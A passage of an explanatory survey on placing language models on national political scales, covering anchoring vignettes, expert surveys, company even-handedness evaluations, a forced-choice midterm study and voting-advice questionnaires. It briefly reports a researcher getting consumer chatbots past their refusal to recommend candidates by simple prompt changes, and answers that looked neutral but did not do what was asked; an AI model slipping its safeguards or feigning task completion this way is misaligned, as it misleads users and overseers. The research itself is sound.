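| Citizens' views of democracy, Africa | 0.054 |
| Voters' left-right, nine European countries | 0.112 |
| Political influence, China and Mexico | 0.903 |

Lin and Lee conclude that voters do only slightly worse than experts. That is fair compared with the Chinese and Mexican survey, where the average Mexican rated the most influential fictional person lower than the average Chinese respondent did, according to Lin and Lee's appendix. But the ratio for voters is ten times the ratio for experts, and nobody has established how low it needs to be.

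The ratio also does not measure disagreement among people in the same country, which was considerable. Only 42% of respondents put the three parties in the intended order without ties, or 62% if ties count as correct. A country's average can be comparable with another's even when many of its voters have trouble using the scale.

To find countries that differ from the rest, Lin and Lee calculated R for every pair of countries and averaged the results for each country. Poland and Hungary had the highest averages. They also had the lowest shares of people who put the parties in the right order, allowing ties, at 47% in Poland and 51% in Hungary, compared with 74% in Sweden. Correcting voters' placements of themselves moved Poland from the second most right-wing of the nine electorates to sixth or seventh, depending on the method, but left Hungary in the top three. A high average R is therefore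 a warning, but it does not show how far the correction will move a country or in which direction.

The problem in Poland and Hungary may lie partly in the vignettes. Each one combined left-wing economics with support for cultural diversity, or right-wing economics with opposition to it. Lin and Lee note that left-wing parties in post-communist countries are often economically conservative. Poland's Law and Justice party combines generous family benefits with conservative social policy. Voters used to such parties may find the fictional parties in the vignettes hard to place, even if they use the scale the same way as voters elsewhere.

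Gere, Kollár and Stefkovics, in *Who's left, who's right?* (2025), reached a more sceptical conclusion from telephone interviews with 30,000 people in 30 European countries. The order in which people placed the vignettes, the average ratings and the distances between them differed significantly from country to country. The two studies are partly compatible, because Lin and Lee found small differences mainly among Western European countries, after telling people which policies to think about, while Gere and colleagues included many more countries. With samples this large, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so their result alone does not show that the differences are big. It is still a good reason not to compare a language model with voters' raw left-right scores across the whole of Europe.

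People within one country can also understand "left" and "right" differently. *Is the left-right scale a valid measure of ideology?* (Bauer et al., 2017) found that Germans from the East and the West gave different answers when asked what the two words meant to them.

### What the vignettes leave open

The correction assumes that everyone who reads a vignette pictures a party with the same position. This is known as vignette equivalence. Bakker and colleagues regard it as confirmed because most experts put the parties in the expected order. But experts can agree on the order while picturing very different amounts of government, since the vignettes contain no tax rates or spending levels, only phrases such as "high taxes" and "small government".

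De la Cerda and colleagues suggest that Danish experts rated the small-government party unusually far right because it looks more extreme from a country with generous welfare programmes. If so, the Danish experts' ratings have a positive shift, and the correction rightly moves Danish parties to the left. But the ratings would look the same if the experts had used the scale normally and pictured a more radical party, since privatising many government operations is a bigger change in a country where the government does more. In that case, the correction introduces an error.

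Experts must also judge fictional and real parties by the same standard. In the 2010 survey, the vignettes came after all the questions about real parties. An expert could rate the national parties relative to one another, then judge the fictional ones, which belong to no country, by an international standard. If all experts did this, they would agree about the vignettes and their estimated shifts would be close to zero, even though the centre of the scale differed between countries. The raw and corrected scores would then correlate almost perfectly and share the same error. The differences between regions suggest that experts apply some of their national standard to the vignettes, but they don't show how much.

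Few scales have vignettes. Only the economic vignettes appeared in every survey that de la Cerda and colleagues combined, so their results don't show whether GAL-TAN scores are comparable outside Europe. Within Europe, they describe the distortion on GAL-TAN as minimal but larger than on economics. Ratings of parties on single issues, such as immigration or regional independence, would need their own vignettes.

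A researcher could place a language model on the corrected scale by summarising its answers as the programme of another fictional party and asking experts in several countries to rate that party along with the vignettes. This would work only if the summary was accurate and the experts all understood it the same way.

Even if experts in two countries use the economic scale identically, it can be more useful in one country than in the other. Suppose the parties in the first country are at 2, 5 and 8 and compete mainly over taxes and spending, while those in the second are at 4, 5 and 6 and mainly dispute whether a region should become independent. A language model at 5 matches the middle party in both countries. In the first, this is a fair guide to which party the model's answers resemble most. In the second, its answers on independence could put it closest to any of the three.

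## American parties as a yardstick for other countries

Tests written for American politics rarely face this difficulty, because they compare a model with only two parties. Some researchers check whether a model treats requests from the two sides alike, others rate its answers on a scale from Democratic to Republican, and others make it pick a candidate. A researcher who wanted to use such a result to place the model among British or German parties would first need to know where the American parties would stand in Europe. A 2017 expert survey found that this depends on the issue.

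### Paired prompts and slanted questions

Anthropic, which develops Claude, measures political bias by sending a model two requests on the same topic from opposite sides, such as one about Democratic health care policy and one about Republican health care policy. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 such pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether both had similar depth and evidence, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused either request.

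On the first criterion, which Anthropic calls even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. When Anthropic also used GPT-5 as a grader, it agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what was requested.

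For newer models, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. The Claude 5.5 models reached 99% in October, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run website. The site found no information on the number of pairs or the grader for that run.

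A high score on Anthropic's evaluation means the model gives both sides similar help. It does not show which side's policies are closer to the model's own answers, so it cannot be used to place the model nearer to one party, even within the United States. Anthropic says it focused on current American debates and did not assess other countries. Its 2026 update discusses elections around the world and describes Anthropic's plans to direct Brazilian users to voting information, but reports no separate bias score for Brazil.

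Adapting the test to another country would take more than translating the prompts. Where the parties agree, as Denmark's do on tax-financed health care, researchers would need new prompt pairs on issues that divide the parties. They would also have to choose which parties to compare, since the eleven on Japan's ballot would make 55 pairings. A model that treats the largest parties of the left and right alike may still neglect a regional party.

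OpenAI writes five versions of each question instead of two. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the questions cover 100 topics drawn from US party platforms and cultural disputes. They range from an emotionally charged liberal version, through a neutral one, to an emotionally charged conservative version. A grading model checks each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
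- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without good reason

The grader gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The worst of the older models, o3, scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

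OpenAI started with American English, but reports that in early results the main forms of bias were the same across regions. It suggests that its method therefore works globally. The list of faults plausibly does, since a model can refuse a question or volunteer an opinion in any country. But a model with a low bias score on American topics could have a high one on Danish topics, and OpenAI gives no scores for other countries. A grader must also know which views have serious support in a country to judge whether an answer covers both sides fairly. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, covers the American and Brazilian elections but still relies on the 2025 evaluation.

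Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) compares Claude's answers across languages using 300,000 conversations. It places the conversations between groups of values, such as emotional warmth and rigour, rather than between parties.

### Ratings from Democratic to Republican

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) presents preliminary results from Princeton researchers who measured the slant of ChatGPT's answers just before the November 2026 midterm elections. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races and used a browser extension to send political questions through each person's own account. They asked every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, then rated each answer from −3 (favours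 the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers used memory.

ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary randomly, so the researchers took the average gap between answers with and without memory and subtracted the gap between two answers under the same setting. The remaining effect of memory was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the scale. On average, memory moved answers towards the user's own party. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation.

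A zero on this scale means that an answer favours neither of two parties. With more parties, an answer can score zero and still be partisan. Suppose an answer to a German user praises the Greens and the Free Democrats but criticises the Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats. It praises one party and criticises another on each side, so the effects could cancel out on a left-right scale. A fair test would need a separate rating for each party.

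In a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular language models, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. But an American and a Dane could reasonably disagree about the slant of the same answer, because each would compare it with their own country's parties.

### Forcing a choice between two candidates

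In October 2026, the research and design studio Convovo told OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 to say whom to vote for in the midterms. It used the models through their APIs, with web search on. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's report, the prompt told the model to name one candidate and not to hedge or list both sides. GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time, and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time.

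These percentages leave out refusals. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives the counts for the main sample of 479 races, each of which the researchers asked about three times:

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Preferred party's share of all answers | 75% | 66% |

The IBTimes UK headline *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) overstates the result, since Grok refused about a quarter of the time. The difference between the models is still very large, and it persisted in safe seats. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

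Convovo's director, Tapan Parikh, believes GPT's preference comes from its training and Grok's from what it finds online. In a follow-up on 30 races without web search, GPT still chose 24 Democrats, while Grok refused to choose in 27 races and picked the Democrat in the other three. 林 reports a similar pattern across all 479 races: Grok refused all three times in 441 of them, and GPT did so in 43. These versions of the prompt also supplied the candidates' names and parties, so the lack of search may not be the only reason Grok's answers changed. Every request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens of extra input that the researchers could not see and that may have contained instructions.

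OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The consumer versions of both chatbots refused to answer the same question, though Parikh later got them to give recommendations by making simple changes to the prompt. Few people seem to ask chatbots whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude included such a request, compared with 5.75% that touched on politics, policy or social issues.

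Even a reliable forced choice shows only which of two parties a model is closer to. Suppose the two American parties are at 2 and 8 on a left-right scale, and models always pick the nearer one. A model at 2 and a model at 4.9 would both choose the left party every time, so their American results would be the same. In a country with parties at 2, 5 and 8, the first model would still choose the left party, but the second would choose the centre party.

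### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test gives everyone the same 62 propositions, regardless of their country's party system, and reports a position on an economic axis and a social axis, each from −10 to 10. Its centre still depends on the choice of propositions, as with any questionnaire.

The results also depend on how researchers give the test. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, cite earlier studies, including one by Röttger and colleagues, that found models' scores highly sensitive to prompt wording and format. They had 27 models write a short essay on each proposition and used another model to rate how far each essay agreed with the proposition. Most models came out economically left and socially liberal. On the economic axis, GPT-4o was near the centre at −0.4, while the later GPT-5 mini scored −6.2.

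Azzopardi and Moshfeghi then told the models to adopt various extreme political roles and measured how much of the compass their positions covered. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored −5.1 on both axes by default but could cover 67% of the space, while DeepSeek-R1 covered only about 1%. This shows how far instructions can move a model, as distinct from random variation between runs. OpenAI makes a more basic objection to the format in *Intellectual freedom by design*, pointing out that most users do not ask ChatGPT to answer a multiple-choice compass test.

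### Where American parties stand in Europe

Struthers, Hare and Bakker (2019), in *Bridging the pond*, tested a way of putting American and European parties on the same scales. In 2017 they surveyed 25 political scientists who lived in the United States but studied the politics of France, Germany or the United Kingdom. These transatlantic experts rated American parties as well as those of the country they studied, so their ratings linked the two continents. A second group of 13 experts on American politics rated the American parties but not the European ones. Both groups also rated three fictional parties.

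The four American reference points were the Democratic Party, the Republican Party, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. The 17 European parties ranged from Germany's Die Linke on the left to the French National Front on the right. The experts used a scale from 0 to 10 to rate overall ideology, economics and social values, as well as positions on immigration, multiculturalism, the environment, positive discrimination, health care and international economic integration.

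The researchers checked whether the transatlantic experts rated the American reference points the same way as the specialists in American politics, and concluded that these points could serve as a valid bridge. They then estimated positions on the general economic and social scales using Bayesian Aldrich-McKelvey scaling, which corrects for how each expert uses the scale.

The Democratic Party was closest to the British Conservatives on health care, but it was among the most left-wing parties in the comparison on immigration and multiculturalism. A model whose answers matched the Democrats' positions would therefore look centre-right by European standards on health care and firmly left-wing on the other two issues.

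The evidence that the two groups agree is stronger for health care than for immigration. With so few experts, a test could easily miss a real difference between the groups, so Struthers and colleagues simulated how often theirs would detect one. If the groups' average ratings of the Democrats had differed by 1.5 points, the test would have detected the difference 99% of the time on health care, 79% on multiculturalism and only 57% on immigration. Even if the groups agree about American parties, the transatlantic experts may rate European parties differently from scholars living in Europe.

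The survey also dates from Trump's first year in office, and the parties have changed since then. In Britain, Reform UK has replaced UKIP, one of the 17 parties, as the Conservatives' main rival on the right.

### Why a single offset fails

The simplest way to convert an American score into a European one would be to add a fixed number, or offset. The experts' ratings of the fictional parties suggest that this fails even on economics alone. Struthers and colleagues report the average ratings by the country each expert studied:

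| Fictional party's economic policy | United States | United Kingdom | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong regulation and redistribution | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Welfare state within a market economy | 3.6 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Small government and low taxes | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 8.0 |

Specialists in European politics put the middle party close to the centre, at 4.7, while specialists in American politics put it clearly on the left, at 3.6. Adding the same number to every American rating would not make them match the European ones, because the middle party's rating would have to rise by 1.1 points and the left party's would have to fall by more than half a point on average. Stretching the scale as well would not help, since a straight-line conversion that fits the two outer parties turns the American 3.6 into about 3.2, even further from 4.7. These averages come from small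 groups, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

The problem is worse with two issues, because the scores can shift in opposite directions. Suppose a model scores 3 out of 10 on both health care and immigration in an American test, the same as the Democrats. On a European scale, the same answers would score 6 on health care and 2 on immigration. These numbers are invented, but the directions of the shifts follow the 2017 findings.

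| | Health care | Immigration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| American score | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Correct offset | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct European position | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Position after adding 1 to both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Adding 1 gives the right average but puts the model two points too far left on health care and two points too far right on immigration. If the Social Democrats are at 4 on both issues, and the Liberals are at 7 on health care and 2 on immigration, the model appears to match the Social Democrats exactly. Its correct scores are 6 on health care and 2 on immigration, which put it closer to the Liberals.

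Even the offset for the average depends on the mix of questions. If three-quarters of the questions concerned health care, the offset would be +2 instead of +1. Researchers could estimate a separate offset for each issue, but only for issues that both countries debate. An American test has no questions about Scottish independence, for example, so there is no score to convert.

### What American tests measure well

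American tests are well suited to comparing models, versions and settings under the same conditions. A constant error by the Princeton judges, for example, would not change the difference between answers with and without memory. The contrast between GPT and Grok in the midterm study doesn't depend on how the political centre is defined. Small differences, however, deserve less weight. Anthropic warns that its results can vary between runs by more than the reported margins of error, so a change from 95% to 96% means little.

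For American users, the two main parties are the right comparison because they are usually the realistic choices on the ballot. Tests based on these parties can also reveal faults that matter in any party system, such as a model refusing one side's requests or volunteering political opinions. Researchers in other countries can look for the same faults with questions about their own politics.

Some comparisons between models may also hold abroad, depending on the issue. Struthers and colleagues found parallels between American and European politics on international economic integration, which cuts across the usual left-right divide on both continents. An American result on trade may therefore carry over better than one on health care. But trade was also one of the hardest issues for checking the experts against each other. For both Sanders and the Republican Party, the test would have missed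 a 1.5-point difference between the two groups of experts about half the time.

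## How many dimensions a country's politics has

A dimension is a group of issues on which the parties' positions predict one another. If parties that want higher taxes nearly always want stricter regulation too, one left-right score can summarise their positions on both issues. If those same parties disagree with one another about trade, that score is a poor guide to their trade policy, and describing them takes a second score. Issues group together differently from country to country, so a language model's answers can look coherent when compared with one country's parties and odd when compared with another's.

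### Finding dimensions in a table of positions

A common way to find dimensions is principal component analysis. Suppose four parties have the following positions, where 0 is the left-wing or liberal end and 10 the right-wing or conservative end:

| Party | Taxes | Regulation | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 7 |

Taxes and regulation have a correlation of 0.8. Neither correlates with abortion, because A and D are at opposite ends on economics but equally conservative on abortion. The analysis then works as follows:

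1. Rescale each issue so that its variance across the parties is 1. The total variance is then 3.
2. Find the weighted sum of the issues that varies most across the parties. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since larger weights would otherwise always give a larger variance. Here the best weights are 0.71 for taxes, 0.71 for regulation and 0 for abortion. The variance of this sum is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8) / 2 = 1.8.
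3. Find the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. This is abortion alone, with a variance of 1.
4. Continue until no variance is left. The last component is the difference between taxes and regulation, with a variance of 0.2.

These variances are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. The first component accounts for 60% of the total variance and the second for 33%, so two numbers per party preserve nearly all the differences in the table. The researcher would probably look at the weights and name the components "economic" and "moral".

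The result depends on which questions the researcher includes. If the researcher adds two more questions about abortion and each party scores the same on them as on the first, the abortion component has a variance of 3 out of a total of 5 and becomes the main dimension, although no party has changed its policies. *Unfolding GAL-TAN* (Kurella and Rapp, 2025) quotes Rovny and Polk's general point that any attempt to find dimensions in data depends on which issues the researcher includes, which in turn depends on what data exist.

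Koedam, Binding and Steenbergen (2025), in *Multidimensional Party Polarization in Europe*, turn the eigenvalues into an effective number of dimensions. They start with two scales, economic and cultural, and ask how far these collapse into one. With a correlation of r between the scales, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r. Dividing each by 2 gives shares p and q, and the effective number is:

ED = p^(−p) × q^(−q)

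The effective number of dimensions is 2 if the two scales are unrelated and 1 if either scale perfectly predicts the other. It cannot exceed 2, so it cannot reveal a third dimension. It also ignores the sign of the correlation between the scales, r, so two countries can have the same effective number even if economic left-wingers are culturally liberal in one and culturally conservative in the other.

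### The United States and Europe

Two parties always lie on a single line, however many issues divide them, so an analysis of just the Democrats and the Republicans would always find one dimension. Evidence about American politics has to come from individual politicians or voters instead. Koedam and colleagues say that American research usually assumes a single ideological axis, and cite Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal's work on votes in Congress. If that assumption holds, a politician's position on taxes is a good guide to their position on abortion.

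Ordinary Americans fit the axis less well. The political scientist Philip Converse found that, in the 1950s, an American's view on one issue usually did not predict their view on another, as Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017) recount in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* The connection has since grown stronger, but mainly among people who follow politics. The standard explanation is that politicians bundle issues to build broad coalitions, and attentive voters learn the bundle from them. If so, there is no reason to expect politicians in other countries to bundle issues the same way.

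One axis is rarely enough to describe party politics in Europe. *Complexity in the European party space* (Bakker, Jolly and Polk, 2012) compared models with different numbers of dimensions, using expert ratings from 24 countries. Models with three dimensions (economic, socio-cultural and European integration) fitted best in every country, but the relationships between the dimensions varied considerably from country to country.

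Those relationships also change over time. According to Rovny and colleagues, the correlation between parties' economic positions and their positions on European integration weakened after 2002 and was effectively zero by 2024. The correlation between their positions on European integration and immigration rose from 0.31 in 2014 to 0.53 in 2024. Positions on Europe have moved closer to the cultural dimension, but positions on immigration still account for only about 28% of the variation in them.

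### How economic and cultural positions pair up

In western Europe, parties on the economic left tend to be culturally liberal. In the east after communism, parties more often combined left-wing economics with cultural conservatism, or right-wing economics with cultural liberalism. Marks and colleagues used a 2002 survey of 238 experts to place 98 western and 73 eastern parties on the economic and cultural (GAL-TAN) scales. In the west, 81 parties were either left-wing and GAL or right-wing and TAN. In the east, 50 were either left-wing and TAN or right-wing and GAL, and only five were left-wing and GAL.

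Marks and colleagues trace the difference to communist rule, which combined economic equality with the suppression of dissent and alternative lifestyles. Reformers who rejected it demanded both free markets and personal freedom. Parties appealing to people who had lost out in the transition defended both economic protection and traditional authority. Social democrats, liberals and conservatives held similar positions in eastern and western Europe, and most of the contrast came from the radical left, agrarian and radical right parties.

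In Latin America, the two scales almost merge. Martínez-Gallardo, de la Cerda and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting party system structuration in Latin America and Europe*, analysed expert ratings on three economic and six socio-cultural policies. They compared models with one and two underlying dimensions, using an index on which 1 is a perfect fit and 0.90 is the usual threshold for a good one. Adding the second dimension raised the fit from 0.709 to 0.943 in Europe, but only from 0.895 to 0.940 in Latin America. They suggest that Latin American campaigns over ethnicity, gender and the environment reinforced demands for redistribution, so few parties emerged to represent a separate cultural cause.

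| Parties | Correlation between economic right and TAN | Effective number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe, 2002 | 0.64 | 1.60 |
| Central and eastern Europe, 2002 | −0.45 | 1.80 |
| Europe as a whole | 0.58 | 1.67 |
| Latin America, 2020 | 0.95 | 1.12 |

The effective numbers come from putting each correlation into the formula. Marks and colleagues gave GAL parties the high scores, so their published correlations have the opposite signs. The first two rows aren't strictly comparable with the others because they use experts' answers to two general questions. Martínez-Gallardo and colleagues instead estimated underlying positions from several policies, which removes some random error and tends to raise the correlation.

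The regional figures can also be misleading about individual countries. In data pooled from 1999 to 2019, Koedam and colleagues found the western pairing in Portugal and the United Kingdom and the reverse in Bulgaria and Romania. In Finland and Estonia, the two scales appeared unrelated. Newer parties have further weakened the regional contrast. Rovny and colleagues describe Poland's Konfederacja as culturally conservative and economically liberal, while the larger Law and Justice party remains on the economic left. In Germany, the Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht combines far-left economics with far-right cultural positions.

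Rovny and Polk (2019), in *New Wine in Old Bottles*, attribute the variation within western Europe to old conflicts over religion. In many Catholic countries, liberals and the church fought over schools and family law in the nineteenth century. The left became secular and the right religious, and economic disputes later merged with this divide. Protestant countries with state churches had less of this conflict, so culture and economics stayed more separate. Spain and Portugal fit the argument, since they have some of the lowest effective numbers of dimensions in Europe. The United Kingdom has an equally low number despite its Protestant state church, so religious history cannot be the whole explanation.

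### Voters' views are less connected

The same pairings are often absent among voters. Malka and colleagues used surveys of 325,802 people in 99 nations between 1989 and 2014. They measured cultural conservatism by attitudes to sexual morality, immigration and women's role in the workforce, and economic conservatism by attitudes to social welfare and private ownership of business. Within each country, they could compare six pairs of attitudes, each with one cultural and one economic attitude.

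Cultural and economic conservatism were significantly positively correlated in only 7% to 21% of nations, depending on the pair of measures, and significantly negatively correlated in 34% to 58%. Malka and colleagues suggest that many people want traditional norms to protect their way of life and government intervention to protect their income. This pattern was most common in post-communist, poorer and socially traditional countries, and among people with little interest in politics.

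The correlations were very weak, however, with averages from −0.013 to −0.058. Even at −0.058, one attitude would account for about 0.3% of the variation in the other. Crude measures are probably part of the reason, since several attitudes rested on a single question and the two questions about social welfare correlated at only 0.22 on average. The results are good evidence against a universal left-right pairing, but weaker evidence that most voters consistently hold the opposite combination.

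Enke (2020) reports that people's policy views correlate across domains in very similar ways throughout the Western world. This conflicts less than it seems to with the finding from 99 nations, because many of those nations are outside the West. Enke also found that the left-right divide on redistribution depends heavily on the policy, particularly on how far its benefits extend beyond people's own community. Choosing different economic questions could therefore change how economic attitudes correlate with cultural ones.

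Even in western Europe, GAL-TAN describes parties better than voters. Kurella and Rapp analysed surveys from 1990 to 2017 and found that voters' attitudes to nationalism, gender roles and the environment remained largely independent of one another. A voter who supports strict climate policy may well hold conservative views on gender. A two-dimensional map of the parties would therefore hide many of the differences between a language model and the voters.

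### One set of answers on two national axes

Suppose a model is economically left-wing and culturally liberal, with a score of 2 on both scales. Country W has the western pairing of positions and country E has the eastern one. Each pair of numbers gives the economic score first, then GAL-TAN:

| | Country W | Country E |
|---|---|---|
| Left party | 2, 2 | 2, 8 |
| Centre party | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Right party | 8, 8 | 8, 2 |
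| Model | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Model's score on the main axis | 2 | 5 |
| Model's distance from the main axis | 0 | 4.2 |

In country W, the main axis runs from left-wing and liberal to right-wing and traditional, and a position on it is the average of the two scores. The model scores 2, the same as the left party. Its answers look consistent because they match that party on everything.

In country E, the main axis runs from left-wing and traditional to right-wing and liberal. To place the model on it, the researcher reverses the GAL-TAN score before averaging, which gives (2 + 8) / 2 = 5. This makes the model look centrist, although it differs from the centre party by three points on each scale. It agrees with the left party on the economy and the right party on culture. Supporting both high taxes and same-sex marriage is logically consistent, but a local reader might call the model self-contradictory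 because no party in country E offers that combination.

The model is the square root of 3² + 3², or about 4.2 points, from the main axis, so a single score on that axis leaves out most of what distinguishes it from the parties. This example is realistic because most models in Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's compass test came out economically left and socially liberal. Only five of the 73 eastern parties had that combination in 2002, though a current study would need a new count.

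### What an average hides

Averaging the original scores would be even worse in country E. All three parties average 5, so they would appear identical. The model averages 2, so it would appear to the left of all of them, including a left party with exactly the same economic policy.

In 2019, two Dutch parties, the Christian ChristenUnie and the socially liberal D66, had nearly the same score for general left-right ideology, but Koedam and colleagues point out that they were far apart on culture. Both belonged to the governing coalition, whose members agreed to keep several cultural issues, including euthanasia, off the agenda. A model placed next to both parties on a left-right scale could still give answers on euthanasia that one of them would find unacceptable.

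The lost information matters to voters as well. Koedam and colleagues used data from 73 elections in 24 countries to estimate how much more likely people are to feel close to a party when the parties are further apart. A one-standard-deviation increase in polarization raised the probability by about 1.6 percentage points when they measured polarization on one left-right scale, and by about 5.5 points when they used both the economic and cultural scales.

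An average can also hide changes in a model. If a new version moves two points to the right on economics and two points towards GAL on culture, its average stays the same. The new version would still have moved away from the left party in country W and towards the right party in country E.

### Issues inside and outside GAL-TAN

A GAL-TAN score is an average of several issues, and their importance varies by country. Marks and colleagues describe Hungarian politics in 2002 as unusually focused on national questions, while the main divide in the Czech Republic was economic. Kurella and Rapp found that nationalism did little to structure voters' opinions in southern Europe, and gender roles did little in the Nordic countries. The anchoring vignettes suggest that European experts use the scale in similar ways, but different issues may still determine a party's score in different countries.

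A model that scores 2 on gender and 8 on immigration belongs near the GAL end in a country where cultural politics is mainly about gender, and near the TAN end in one where it is mainly about immigration. Giving both issues equal weight puts the model at 5 in both countries, which describes its answers poorly in either.

The GAL-TAN question does not cover some national divisions, such as whether a region should become independent. The common social scale for 2014 in *Analyzing the Cross-National Comparability of Party Positions* places Spain's Socialist party right beside Esquerra Republicana de Catalunya (ERC), although ERC supports Catalan independence and the Socialists oppose it. Convergència i Unió, which led the Catalan government that held an unofficial independence vote that year, is in the more conservative half of the scale. A model could therefore have the same social score as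 ERC even if its answers opposed independence, the party's central aim.

Japanese politics has long been divided over Article 9 of the constitution, which renounces war. The Liberal Democratic Party wants to amend the constitution to recognise the country's armed forces explicitly, while the Japanese Communist Party defends Article 9 as it stands. A model that supports both same-sex marriage and the amendment would look liberal on GAL-TAN, but the score would not reflect its agreement with the Liberal Democrats about defence.

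Disputes about democratic institutions may also need a scale. The 2024 CHES was the first to include questions on whether parties accept limits on executive power and the independence of judges. Rovny and colleagues combined the two answers and found that the result correlated with support for European integration at 0.73 in the east and 0.55 in the west. A party's position on integration is therefore a fairly good guide to its position on these institutions in the east, but it leaves more than two-thirds of the variation unexplained in the west.

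### National maps and common maps

A researcher can handle these differences by estimating a separate map for each country from the issues its parties dispute. A Spanish map could include an axis for regional independence and a Japanese one an axis for defence. Such maps are better for finding the party closest to a model, because they include the issues that divide each country's parties. But their axes have no shared meaning, so a model that scores 3 on both the first Spanish axis and the first Japanese axis has not taken the same position in both countries.

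National maps can also be unstable, because most countries have few parties. If a fourth party enters country W at 2 on economics and 8 on GAL-TAN, a position similar to that of the Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht, the correlation between the scales falls from 1 to 0.45 and the effective number of dimensions rises from 1 to 1.8. Koedam and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting parties by vote share, so a small newcomer has less influence.

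A common map uses the same axes for every country, such as the economic scale that Bakker and colleagues built with vignettes. Researchers can use it to test whether a model's answers about Denmark are further left than its answers about Spain. Chen and colleagues use this approach to place models on the two CHES scales in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. But an issue missing from the axes cannot affect the result, even if it decides elections in one of the countries.

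The two approaches can be combined. For Spain, a researcher could report a model's economic and GAL-TAN positions on the common scales, then add a third score for regional independence based on Spanish questions. The first two scores would allow comparisons with other countries, and all three would identify the nearest Spanish party. The researcher would still have to decide how much weight to give each axis. If the model is one point from the Socialists on economics and four points away on independence, equal weights may put it closer to another party. A voter who cares only about taxes would still consider the Socialists a good match for the model.

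## Placing a model with national voting advice questionnaires

A researcher can use a voting advice questionnaire to compare a language model with a country's parties without first choosing political axes. Much of this work uses Germany's Wahl-O-Mat. People opened its 2025 federal edition more than 26 million times, according to *Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Kurtulus and Kruspe, 2025).

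### Collecting the answers

The questionnaire determines both the statements and the possible answers. The Wahl-O-Mat has 38 statements, and parties and voters can agree, disagree or choose neutral. Smartvote, its Swiss counterpart, has no neutral option. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) explains that Smartvote's four answers count as 100 (yes), 75 (rather yes), 25 (rather no) and 0 (no). That study left out 8 of the 75 questions because they ask people to divide up a budget, so it lost some of the fiscal questions on which left and right often differ most.

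The researcher then puts each statement to the model in a separate prompt, so that one answer can't influence the next. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024), in *GermanPartiesQA*, told models in German that they had to answer every prompt with "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, also had the models put the answer between special tags. One of the models they tested, DeepSeek R1, generates long reasoning before its answer, and the tags let a program find the answer in the text.

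Some models still refuse to answer. Batzner and colleagues counted a refusal as neutral, while Kurtulus and Kruspe counted it as a mismatch with every party. A researcher could also leave the refused statements out of the score. Suppose a model refuses half the statements, and on the other half agrees 80% with the Greens and 30% with the far-right AfD. Leaving out the refusals gives scores of 80% and 30%. Counting them as mismatches gives 40% and 15%. Counting them as neutral gives 65% and 40%, if a neutral answer earns half credit and neither party was neutral on any statement. Researchers should therefore report the number of refusals with any agreement score.

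Answers can also vary from run to run. Batzner and colleagues put every statement to each model ten times, and a party's score typically varied by about one percentage point. Kurtulus and Kruspe ran each statement 100 times at temperature zero, because hosted models' answers can still vary at that setting, and averaged the results. But averaging turns 50 agreements and 50 disagreements into a neutral answer, which the model never gave. Reporting the share of each answer avoids this.

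### The agreement formula

The agreement between a party and a model is one minus their average difference, divided by the range of the scale:

A = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |a_s − b_s| / R

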